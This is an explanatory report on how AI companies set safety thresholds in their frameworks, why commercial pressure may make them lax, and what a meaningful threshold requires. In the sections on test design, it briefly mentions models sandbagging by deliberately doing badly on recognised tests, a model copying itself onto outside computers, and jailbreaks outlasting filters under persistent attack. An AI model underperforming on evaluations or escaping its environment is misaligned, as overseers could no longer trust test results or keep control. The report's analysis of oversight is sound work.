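# Are AI companies' own safety thresholds too low, and what would make one meaningful?

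## What safety thresholds are and who sets them

A safety threshold is a stated level at which an AI company is supposed to change its decision about a model, the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Depending on which side of the level the model falls, the company may have to add safeguards, withhold the model from customers or stop developing it. Companies write these levels into *safety frameworks*, which are published policies on severe AI risks that set out what the company tests for, which results trigger action and what that action is.

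OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a high bar for "severe" harm, which must kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview by a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, lists the three most common dangers in the frameworks: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

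### One model, from test result to release

Suppose that a company has finished training a new model and wants to sell access to it. The company and its numbers are fictional.

Before testing begins, the company picks one way its model could lead to disaster: a person with undergraduate-level knowledge of biology uses it to plan how to make a known pathogen. The company then sets a *capability trigger*, a level of dangerous ability that requires safeguards once a model reaches it. Here, the model reaches the trigger if it at least doubles the share of such people who produce a workable plan. The trigger is based on *uplift*, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task, compared with the tools they would otherwise have.

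The testers give a hundred novices an ordinary search engine, and ten succeed. They give another hundred both the search engine and the model, and twenty-five succeed. The model has multiplied the success rate by 2.5, which puts it over the trigger. That result depends a good deal on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. If they had not removed the model's tendency to refuse such requests, perhaps only fourteen of the novices using it would have succeeded, and the same model would have been below the trigger.

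OpenAI uses both test scores and judgment to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, staff first run automated tests that stand in for the dangerous ability, having decided beforehand which scores would suggest that the model has it. Some of these tests can help to rule a threshold out, but a high score does not prove that the model has crossed it. OpenAI therefore also weighs evidence from experts who attack the model and from outside evaluators before making what it calls a "holistic judgment". It leans towards caution, treating the abilities drawn out in a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule the possibility out.

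When the fictional model reaches the trigger, the company can still release it but must build safeguards. The company now needs a *pass mark*, a score that a model must reach on a test of behaviour or safeguards before release. Its filter for dangerous requests must stop at least 990 of 1,000 attempts by hired attackers. The first version stops 970 and fails, and the second stops 994 and passes. Another pass mark requires the model to stay truthful in at least 95 of 100 test conversations that give it a reason to lie, and it does so in 96.

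Six attacks in a thousand still get through. The company estimates the *residual risk*, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, at 1 in 20,000 a year for an attack that kills a thousand people. This is below the company's *risk tolerance*, the highest probability of a harm of a given size that a decision-maker accepts, which it has set at 1 in 10,000, so it can release the model. If the estimate had been 1 in 2,000, the company would have had to hold the model back even though it had met every pass mark. Unlike this fictional company, real developers tend to state their risk tolerance in words rather than numbers. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, requires that risks be "acceptable".

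A company may argue that it should measure a model's *marginal risk*, which is the risk the model adds to a baseline, such as a world in which rivals' models are already available. If a rival already sells a model that is just as useful to a terrorist, the new one may add little risk. This argument can be sound, but it can let through a model that would exceed the company's tolerance if judged alone.

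A *red line* is an outcome, ability, behaviour or use that the company rules out whatever the benefit. If the company has promised never to release a model that copies itself onto outside computers, and the model does this during a test, the promise rules out release regardless of the filter's score or the risk estimate. A capability trigger, even one with severe consequences, differs from a red line because the company can continue once it meets certain conditions. For instance, when a model reaches the upper level of OpenAI's framework, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development only until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

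Thresholds can also apply to decisions made before a model's release to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research in sealed-off environments to use by the company's own staff, and another before release outside the company. A developer would check the fictional model against its thresholds more than once before release, and may check a model against some of them even if it never reaches customers.

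### Why "too low" is ambiguous

Critics often say that companies' thresholds are too low, which is the right complaint about a lax pass mark. If the fictional company had asked its filter to stop only 950 attacks in 1,000, the first version, which stopped 970, would have gone into the product. A capability trigger, however, is lax when it is too high. If the company had set the trigger at a tripling of the novices' success, the model would have fallen short of it and gone on sale with no filter.

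This report therefore uses "lax" rather than "too low" to describe a threshold that lets through a model that should be stopped or subjected to safeguards. A risk tolerance is lax if the accepted probability is too high, and a red line is lax if it rules out too little. A company can also be too strict, setting a trigger so low or a pass mark so high that it holds back a useful model without improving safety.

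In August 2025 xAI (2025) published a *Risk Management Framework* with quantitative thresholds that it "may utilize". One of them, as quoted in the critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, was a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Expressed as an honesty score, that is a pass mark of just over one half, which is low. The critique also objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misbehaviour. If that is right, a stricter threshold on the same test would not fix the problem.

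*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, expresses moderate worry about the framework's capability thresholds, especially those for cyberattack ability. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra was its first model to reach the upper of the two levels for cyberattack ability. This came less than seventeen months after the framework's April 2025 version. It shows that the threshold could be reached, but whether the threshold was too lax depends on how much harm a model just below it could do. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower level, where its framework already requires some safeguards.

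### From first frameworks to law

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its policy to 19 September of that year. OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version of its framework on 18 December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write similar policies by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later.

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR found capability triggers in nine of them, conditions for halting a release in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and an intention to draw out a model's full ability during tests in seven. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all four elements. xAI's lacked conditions for halting development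 and an intention to draw out full ability.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of these practices remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and to comply with it. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers. Companies in both places still choose where to set their thresholds.

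The laws have nonetheless changed what companies publish. xAI (2025) wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with the California act. OpenAI (2026) kept the *Preparedness Framework* as its foundation and added the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The newer document includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident, while the older one starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.

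### Who sets what

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most explicit about who makes the decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and decide what to do with the model as a result. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, they also need explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that has a say in who sits on the board.

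| Company | Framework and date | Names of its levels | Who decides | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Capability thresholds without ranks: non-novel and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and the Trust | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves, in consultation with the Trust |
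| OpenAI | *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, 15 April 2025 | High, Critical | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees | The Safety Advisory Group can recommend updates |
| Google DeepMind | *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.0, on METR's list of December 2025 | Critical Capability Levels | The company | The company |
| xAI | *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, 30 June 2026 | "Risk tiers", without names or definitions | No person or body named | No person or body named |

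The entries are not equally firm. Anthropic lists its thresholds in a table alongside its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry, but it does not commit to following those recommendations if rivals do not. It has also issued nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026. OpenAI's levels are older but may not last much longer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was redrafting the framework as Astra neared the Critical level. xAI's current document lists the dangers the company tests for but not the results that would lead it to hold back a model.

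Outsiders have a mostly small role in some of these arrangements. OpenAI "may" consult external experts. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were right. The companies' leaders have begun to discuss thresholds that would apply to all of them. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, but left open how to enforce them. For now, each company writes its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and decides what the results mean.

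This raises the questions of whether the levels are too lax and how an outsider could tell. A model may stay under its trigger and pass its tests because it is safe, or because the company has a *convenient threshold*, one placed, worded or measured so that it is unlikely to change the company's plans. The published result can be the same in both cases. A *meaningful threshold* is one that a dangerous model would probably fail, and whose failure changes what the company does. To find out which kind a company has, an outsider needs to know how a dangerous model would have scored and what the company would have done about it.

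## The argument that companies will set lax thresholds

The case for distrusting company thresholds does not assume that anyone at these companies is careless or dishonest. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to company safety policies, and puts the blame on a system in which companies write the rules and then judge themselves. The argument runs as follows:

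1. A company gains from releasing its models.
2. Crossing a threshold is costly, because the company must then add safeguards, delay or stop.
3. The company controls the definition of the threshold, the test and the response to the result.
4. Nobody outside the company can overrule it.
5. Therefore, the company's thresholds will tend to be lax.

Anyone can check premises 1 to 4 against the record. The conclusion is an inference that depends on an assumption missing from the list, namely that the gain from release influences the people who write and apply the thresholds, and that no other pressure counters that influence as strongly.

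### How well the premises hold

Premise 1 has good support, at least for Anthropic, which made its share prospectus public in October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, and cannot cancel most of them. Slower growth could strain Anthropic's finances because its income depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. An unreleased model brings in no customer revenue to cover those costs. However, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, so it could probably survive a delay of some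 months.

It is less clear how hard investors will push for release. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount the stock, but that is a forecast and doesn't show what investors have demanded.

Premise 2 is true of some thresholds but barely true of others. If the required safeguards already exist, a company loses little by declaring that a model has reached the threshold. But if the promised response is a halt, the company may lose its place among the leaders. If the argument is right, thresholds should therefore be laxest where the promised response would hurt the company most.

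Companies largely confirm premise 3 themselves. Anthropic tells investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It also controls the wording of its thresholds. In early 2026 its threshold for automated research was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities advance or doubling the productivity of researchers, and a model could plausibly do the latter much sooner. Anthropic settled the meaning in the next version and described the change as minor. Outsiders had asked for the clarification, so the episode is evidence that Anthropic controls the wording, but not that it has abused that control.

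Premise 4 is too strong. Gallagher notes that California's law carries a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, when OpenAI was valued at $730 billion, and that no independent body exists to settle a dispute over what a framework requires before a model ships. Anthropic meets its duties under that law through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its main policy as voluntary in *Voluntary commitments*. But governments can still intervene by other means. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post, reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models on 12 June 2026. If that account is right, an outsider did overrule the company, though the post describes the order as an official's reading of the moment rather than a rule the company had accepted beforehand.

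Premise 4 is easier to defend if it claims only that no outsider routinely has the power to overturn, before release, a company's finding that a model is below a threshold. Checks inside a company may also be weak. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic's founders collectively hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

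### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Outsiders can rarely see whether commercial gain influences a safety judgement. The best testimony comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. He explained his reasons in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), on the day Anthropic published the new version.

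The pressure concerned two thresholds that Anthropic had not declared crossed. CBRN-4 covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI R&D-5 covered a dramatic acceleration of AI research. People generally read the old policy as requiring Anthropic, at either threshold, to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft by state-backed programmes. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it to a similar degree.

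Declaring a crossing could thus have been "extremely damaging to the company", and he thought the public would gain little from it. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky's report of the pressure is first-hand and awkward for an employee to admit, though it also helped his argument that Anthropic should drop the commitment that produced the pressure. His opinion that the calls remained reasonable is weaker evidence, because he is judging his colleagues and partly himself, and people are poor at noticing a bias that everyone around them shares. One reader, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, raised Karnofsky's financial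 interest in the company through marriage. That interest is a reason to want a second opinion, but it does not show that he is wrong.

If Karnofsky is right, a severe response can make the measurement lax, because the more a company stands to lose by declaring a threshold crossed, the harder its staff will look for reasons to say that the model has not crossed it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, find a related problem in the old policy's escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals did not match them. Relying on that clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models' marginal risk was small even when it was not. If critics demand heavier consequences but leave the same people in charge of the test, those people may never find that a model has crossed the threshold.

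Anthropic acted quite differently at a threshold that was less burdensome to meet. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters against help with chemical and biological weapons and stronger security for model weights. It did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later, despite a well-resourced randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's announcement of its new policy, likewise describes applying safeguards as a precaution when the company was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. Premises 1 to 4 would lead one to expect the opposite, unless the difference was that Anthropic could build the ASL-3 safeguards, demanding as they were, without stopping development.

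### The prediction that companies would drop their policies

On 29 July 2024, about a year and a half before the rewrite, Hermle and Leicht predicted in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that a company needs enormous investment to stay among the leaders, and that its investors and suppliers of computing power will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. On this view, even a company founded for safety ends up behaving like one that maximises profit.

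Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 partly fits the prediction that companies will easily discard inconvenient commitments. The commitment had become inconvenient, and the company dropped it. It is harder to defend the claim that this happened easily, since Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and describes a long, difficult process. "Discard" is also too strong. Williams and Freund had worried most about losing the pause, but they point out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the risks of its models.

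The prediction that companies will discard their commitments also doesn't show that they set lax thresholds from the start, since a company has no need to discard a commitment that was already lax. If Hermle and Leicht are right, the early thresholds were strict enough to be a burden, and companies loosen them later, when a capable model is close and they revise their policies. An outsider who examined only the first version of a policy would miss this change.

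Karnofsky's own expectations are close to theirs. He writes that a company with little interest in reducing risk will probably abandon such a commitment when it would clearly constrain the company, and he does not believe that any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. He agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies". Some early supporters had already made similar points. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay in favour of the policies, said that voluntary adoption was no substitute for regulation.

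### Where the objections bite

**Companies know their systems best.** Gallagher accepts that there was a reasonable case for letting companies lead, because they had the deepest technical understanding and conventional regulation could not keep pace. This is a reason not to treat premise 3 as a scandal in itself. An outsider who didn't know how a model behaves might set a trigger too high or too low. But companies' knowledge doesn't remove their motive to set lax thresholds. Staff who know exactly how a model will score are best placed to write either a useful threshold or one that the model will clear.

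**Lax companies face damage to their reputation and pushback from staff and customers.** This objection challenges the unstated assumption that nothing discourages companies from setting lax thresholds. Anthropic tells investors that failures in managing AI safety could harm its brand and results, and a company preparing to sell shares has reason to take such harm seriously. Staff can push back too. Karnofsky found that Anthropic's public goal of resisting *jailbreaks* (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) aligned many busy teams. He believes that the policy worked mostly by making it embarrassing to endanger a publicly declared goal. One commenter on LessWrong claimed that many people had relied on the promise to pause, even when choosing careers. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he could not recall encountering this first-hand.

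The discipline is nevertheless uneven. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any developer could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation. A careless company would then bear only part of the damage it caused, and careful companies would bear some of the rest. The discipline is weaker still for the largest harms. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Reputation probably works better against frequent, visible failures than against the rare disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, which would ruin the company anyway.

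Customers do not always favour caution. The US government wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, which would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports a warning in the prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.

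**Companies have held models back even when it hurt them commercially.** The Pentagon dispute shows that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss to keep a red line on how its models are used. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a public reply to a critic that the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thinks Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

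These cases refute the claim that companies always put commercial gain first, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that companies tend to set lax thresholds. It also matters whether a threshold caused the delay or executives decided case by case. If a company holds back a model that its written thresholds would have allowed it to release, its management deserves credit, but the decision is also a reason to doubt the thresholds.

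**Early thresholds are guesses that should be revised.** Karnofsky saw the first policy as a first version, and complains that people treated it as sacred. Anthropic found its preset levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, yet the company could not tell whether they had definitively reached the threshold. A company that learns this should change its levels, and Williams and Freund welcome continued revision. So a loosened threshold is not proof of bad faith. Critics in the LessWrong comments replied that they had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, not to remove the promise to pause, and one argued that a commitment the company can change at any time is no commitment. The uncertainty of early thresholds therefore justifies revisions based on new evidence about danger much better than revisions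 made because the company discovered that compliance would be expensive.

### The suspicion that strictness serves the leaders

Other critics suspect that the leading companies may instead gain by stressing danger, because strict rules would burden cheaper rivals. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, on this question. Von Thun thinks many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". But he also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic lack "huge moats", meaning lasting protection from competitors, and warns against letting them form "a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the companies' calls to slow down suspicious and sees both safety concerns and commercial anxiety behind them.

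AI companies face real competition from rivals, many of them Chinese, that publish *open-weight* models, which customers can download, modify and run on their own computers at lower cost. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate from Mozilla that such models were little more than four months behind the leading closed American ones.

A strict voluntary threshold binds only the company that adopts it, so it does not burden these rivals. The suspicion is credible only if a leader's private practice later becomes law, a route Karnofsky describes with approval. He hoped from the start that company policies would serve as a testbed for regulation, and he has observed that lawmakers find it much easier to require what developers already do.

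If the suspicion is correct, leading companies would probably favour rules that they already meet and rivals cannot, and avoid any threshold that would stop their own next model. A legal duty to monitor users and block dangerous requests would suit them, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot do either once people run the model on their own machines. The leaders would probably also be willing to declare their own models dangerous, as long as they could keep selling them with safeguards. OpenAI's rating of Astra as Critical for cyberattacks would be consistent with this, but an honest test of a dangerous model would produce the same rating.

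The two suspicions are therefore compatible. A company could set lax thresholds where they would restrict its own work and push for strict ones where they would restrict others. It could also be right about the danger in both cases. People can strip refusals out of open-weight models, and a rule against that may be justified even if it helps OpenAI.

### What would tell a motive from a lax threshold

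Anthropic adopted costly safeguards in May 2025, before it had proof of danger, and gave up its commitment to pause in February 2026. Its basic motive was the same both times, so that motive alone cannot show which thresholds are lax.

Commercial pressure makes a company's safety report weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 models in 100 are dangerous, and that a company with no stake in the result reports "below the threshold" for 95% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. After such a report, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 20% to about 3%. Now suppose that commercial pressure leads another company to give the same report for 60% of dangerous models, while its rate for safe models is still 95%. The chance then falls only to about 14%, even though most of the company's "below the threshold" reports are still true.

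The public needs evidence about a company's conduct to tell which kind of company it is dealing with. The following observations would help, and none of them requires knowing what executives intend.

| Observation | Would suggest laxity | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers examine the same model with the same access | They often find it over a trigger when the company does not | They usually agree, or find the company stricter |
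| The company declares triggers reached | Only when the response is cheap or already in place | On similar evidence whether the response is cheap or expensive |
| The company revises a threshold | Mostly loosens it, shortly before a model would cross it | Tightens some and loosens others, citing new evidence about danger |
| A model fails a test | The company reinterprets the test or finds an exemption | The company delays, restricts or repairs the model, then tests it again |
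| A model below the trigger goes on sale | It gives serious help with the very harm that the trigger covers | Independent studies and misuse reports show little added harm |
| The company proposes rules for everyone | They burden rivals and leave its own plans untouched | They would also delay or restrict its own models |

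## What a meaningful threshold requires

An outsider may need years to learn from a company's conduct whether its thresholds are lax. But some faults are visible in the wording of a threshold or the design of its test, and anyone can look for these before a model comes near the threshold. A company has to get seven things right to write a meaningful threshold.

### Seven requirements

Suppose a company wants to prevent criminals with no hacking skills from using its next model to shut down a hospital's computers. Before training the model, it publishes the following rule, which meets all seven requirements.

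> An outside laboratory will switch off the model's refusals and give the model a week to attack each of 40 replica hospital networks. If the model takes control of 10 or more, the company will not release it until the laboratory finds that the safeguards block at least 99% of requests for help with such attacks. The laboratory will publish its results without asking the company's permission.

The company explains that, by its estimate, a model that can take control of 20 of the replicas would endanger real hospitals. Each change below spoils the rule in a different way.

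A company could set a threshold without naming the harm it wants to prevent. It might require the same safeguards for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and set the limit low enough to cover any dangerous model. Outsiders could check the figure easily. But the limit would also cover many harmless models, and nobody could argue that it was too high or too low, because the company would not have said what it was for.

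The rule should be clear enough that two outsiders with the same results would agree on whether the model had crossed the threshold. They might well disagree if the company promised to hold back any model that gave criminals "meaningful help" against hospitals. Adding numbers does not always prevent such disagreement. Anthropic's old threshold for automated research referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could be read in two ways. A rule can also be clear without numbers. For example, the company could name three outside specialists in hospital security and treat the model as over the threshold if two of them judged that it was. Outsiders would then agree on whether the model had crossed the threshold under the rule, even if they thought the specialists were wrong.

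*The company has to set the level before it sees the result.* Suppose it publishes everything except the number, learns that the model took over 12 networks, and then announces a trigger of 15. That trigger is still below 20 and might have been defensible a year earlier, but it is worthless as evidence now because the company could have picked a number above any score. A company can still revise its levels as it learns, as long as the new level applies to models it has not yet tested.

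The rule also needs *a test that a dangerous model would fail*, which for a capability trigger means one where the model would reach the trigger. A model that could take over 25 hospitals for a criminal willing to wait might take over only three replicas if the laboratory gives it ten minutes on each network instead of a week. The same could happen if a model recognised the test and deliberately did badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

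Now suppose the company keeps the week-long test but raises the trigger to 20, the level at which it expects real danger. This removes the safety margin. A model capable of taking over 20 networks might manage only 16 in the laboratory, because the testers were less inventive than criminals would be, or because someone released a better tool for steering the model a month later. That model would not reach the trigger of 20, though a trigger of 10 would have caught it.

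A threshold lacks *a specified response* if the company says only that it will "consider appropriate measures" when a model takes control of 10 or more networks, because the company could keep that promise by discussing measures without adopting any.

Finally, the company could have its own staff run the test and announce only that the model was below the trigger. Even if the rest of the rule were sound, the public would have to take the result on trust without *outside checking*. An auditor could help a little by confirming that the company ran its tests on schedule, but that wouldn't show that the tests work.

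### What a pass is worth

A test's power to catch dangerous models is the easiest of these qualities to quantify. The arithmetic used to show how commercial pressure weakens a company's report also applies to the test the report is based on.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. The *prior*, the chance that a model is dangerous before anyone sees a test result, is 10%. Suppose also that 95% of the 900 safe models, or 855, pass the test. If 80% of the dangerous models pass too, 80 of the 935 passing models are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 8.6%. If only 5% of the dangerous models pass, five of the 860 passing models are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance to about 0.6%.

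In general, if *p* is the prior, *d* the share of dangerous models that pass and *s* the share of safe models that pass, then:

P(dangerous, given a pass) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

In both cases the company can truthfully announce that its model passed a test that 95% of safe models pass. Raising that figure to 100% would barely help, since a pass on the weaker test would still leave an 8.2% chance that the model is dangerous. How much a pass lowers the chance of danger depends almost entirely on *d*, which companies can estimate only by running the test on models they know to be dangerous, such as models they have deliberately trained to have the ability in question.

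A company also can't easily make up for a weak test by adding more weak tests. Suppose it runs ten tests with independent results, and 80% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones pass each test. A model that passes all ten still has a 2% chance of being dangerous, more than three times the chance after passing the stronger test once. About 40% of safe models would fail at least one test. Assuming independence is also generous, because if a model passed the first test because the testers left its refusals on throughout, or because it was sandbagging, it would probably pass the others for the same reason.

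Even the stronger test fails 45 safe models along with 95 dangerous ones, so about a third of the failures are false alarms. A company that delays all 140 models acts reasonably, but it also holds back 45 products that would have done no serious harm. This is a reason to examine a failed model more closely and run a second, better test before banning it permanently.

The assurance a test gives also depends on the prior probability that a model is dangerous. If half of all models were dangerous, a model that passed the stronger test would still have a 5% chance of being dangerous, more than eight times the earlier figure. The prior will change as models become more capable, so a test that once gave enough assurance may stop doing so even if the test stays the same.

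### Pairing a trigger with a safeguard

A company can have a sensible capability trigger and a demanding pass mark for its safeguards and still face too much risk if the two don't fit together. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method that draws on older high-risk industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) summarises the method.

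The method starts from a risk tolerance. The company then chooses a *key risk indicator*, a measurable stand-in for the level of risk. This is usually the model's ability, but it can also be something outside the model, such as the skill of likely attackers. The company pairs it with a *key control indicator*, a measurable stand-in for how well the safeguards work, such as the share of jailbreaks that succeed. Each indicator has a threshold. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold (the capability trigger), the control indicator must meet the corresponding one (the pass mark). If the safeguards cannot meet the pass mark, the company pauses development or release until they can.

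The company must also justify the pair by setting out, step by step, how the harm could occur and showing that safeguards that only just meet the pass mark would keep the residual risk below its tolerance.

The fictional company from the beginning, whose filter stopped 994 of 1,000 attacks, put its residual risk at 1 in 20,000 a year, within its tolerance of 1 in 10,000. That estimate would be right if the risk without a filter were 1 in 120 a year and each would-be attacker tried to get past the filter once. But an attacker who tries 100 times, with the same independent chance of success each time, gets through about 45% of the time. The residual risk is then about 1 in 265 a year, nearly forty times the tolerance. The company's estimate was wrong because of its assumption about how an attack would happen, even though the trigger, the pass mark and the test result are unchanged.

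Real attackers are likely to persist. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the AI safety startup Gray Swan found that models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers seven criteria and 21 indicators by which outsiders can judge a framework, whereas Campos and colleagues describe the parts one should contain. Each criterion is graded from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). Alaga and colleagues expect the first version of any framework to be insufficient, and they see nothing shameful in that. But they argue that companies should not "grade their own homework", and that governments should ultimately judge whether a framework is adequate, with advice from academics and civil society.

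The rubric also contains a useful suggestion about how to combine grades. In a footnote, its authors propose that evaluators might multiply the scores for a framework's effectiveness, adherence and assurance instead of adding them. Suppose a framework scores 0.9 on the first two and zero on the third. The average is 0.6, which sounds respectable, but the product is zero. (The proposed formula gives each score a weight as well, though in a product the weights change every framework's total by the same factor and so cannot alter the ranking.)

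Multiplying scores for the seven requirements works better than averaging them, because some single changes made the hospital rule nearly useless. But multiplication is too harsh for other requirements, such as the safety margin, since a thin margin makes a threshold less useful but not worthless.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

Alaga and her co-authors did not apply their rubric to real companies. Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, turned Campos and colleagues' method into 65 criteria and applied them to twelve published frameworks. Three members of Stelling's team, Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, had also worked on the original method.

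The criteria cover four areas that count equally: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers scored each framework on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% meant the company had not mentioned the matter, 50% meant it had addressed it moderately with important gaps, and 100% meant the commitment was exemplary. They gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything for consistency. The researchers weighted the criteria by their own judgement of importance and published a reason for each of the 780 scores.

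| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
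| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 39% | 75% |

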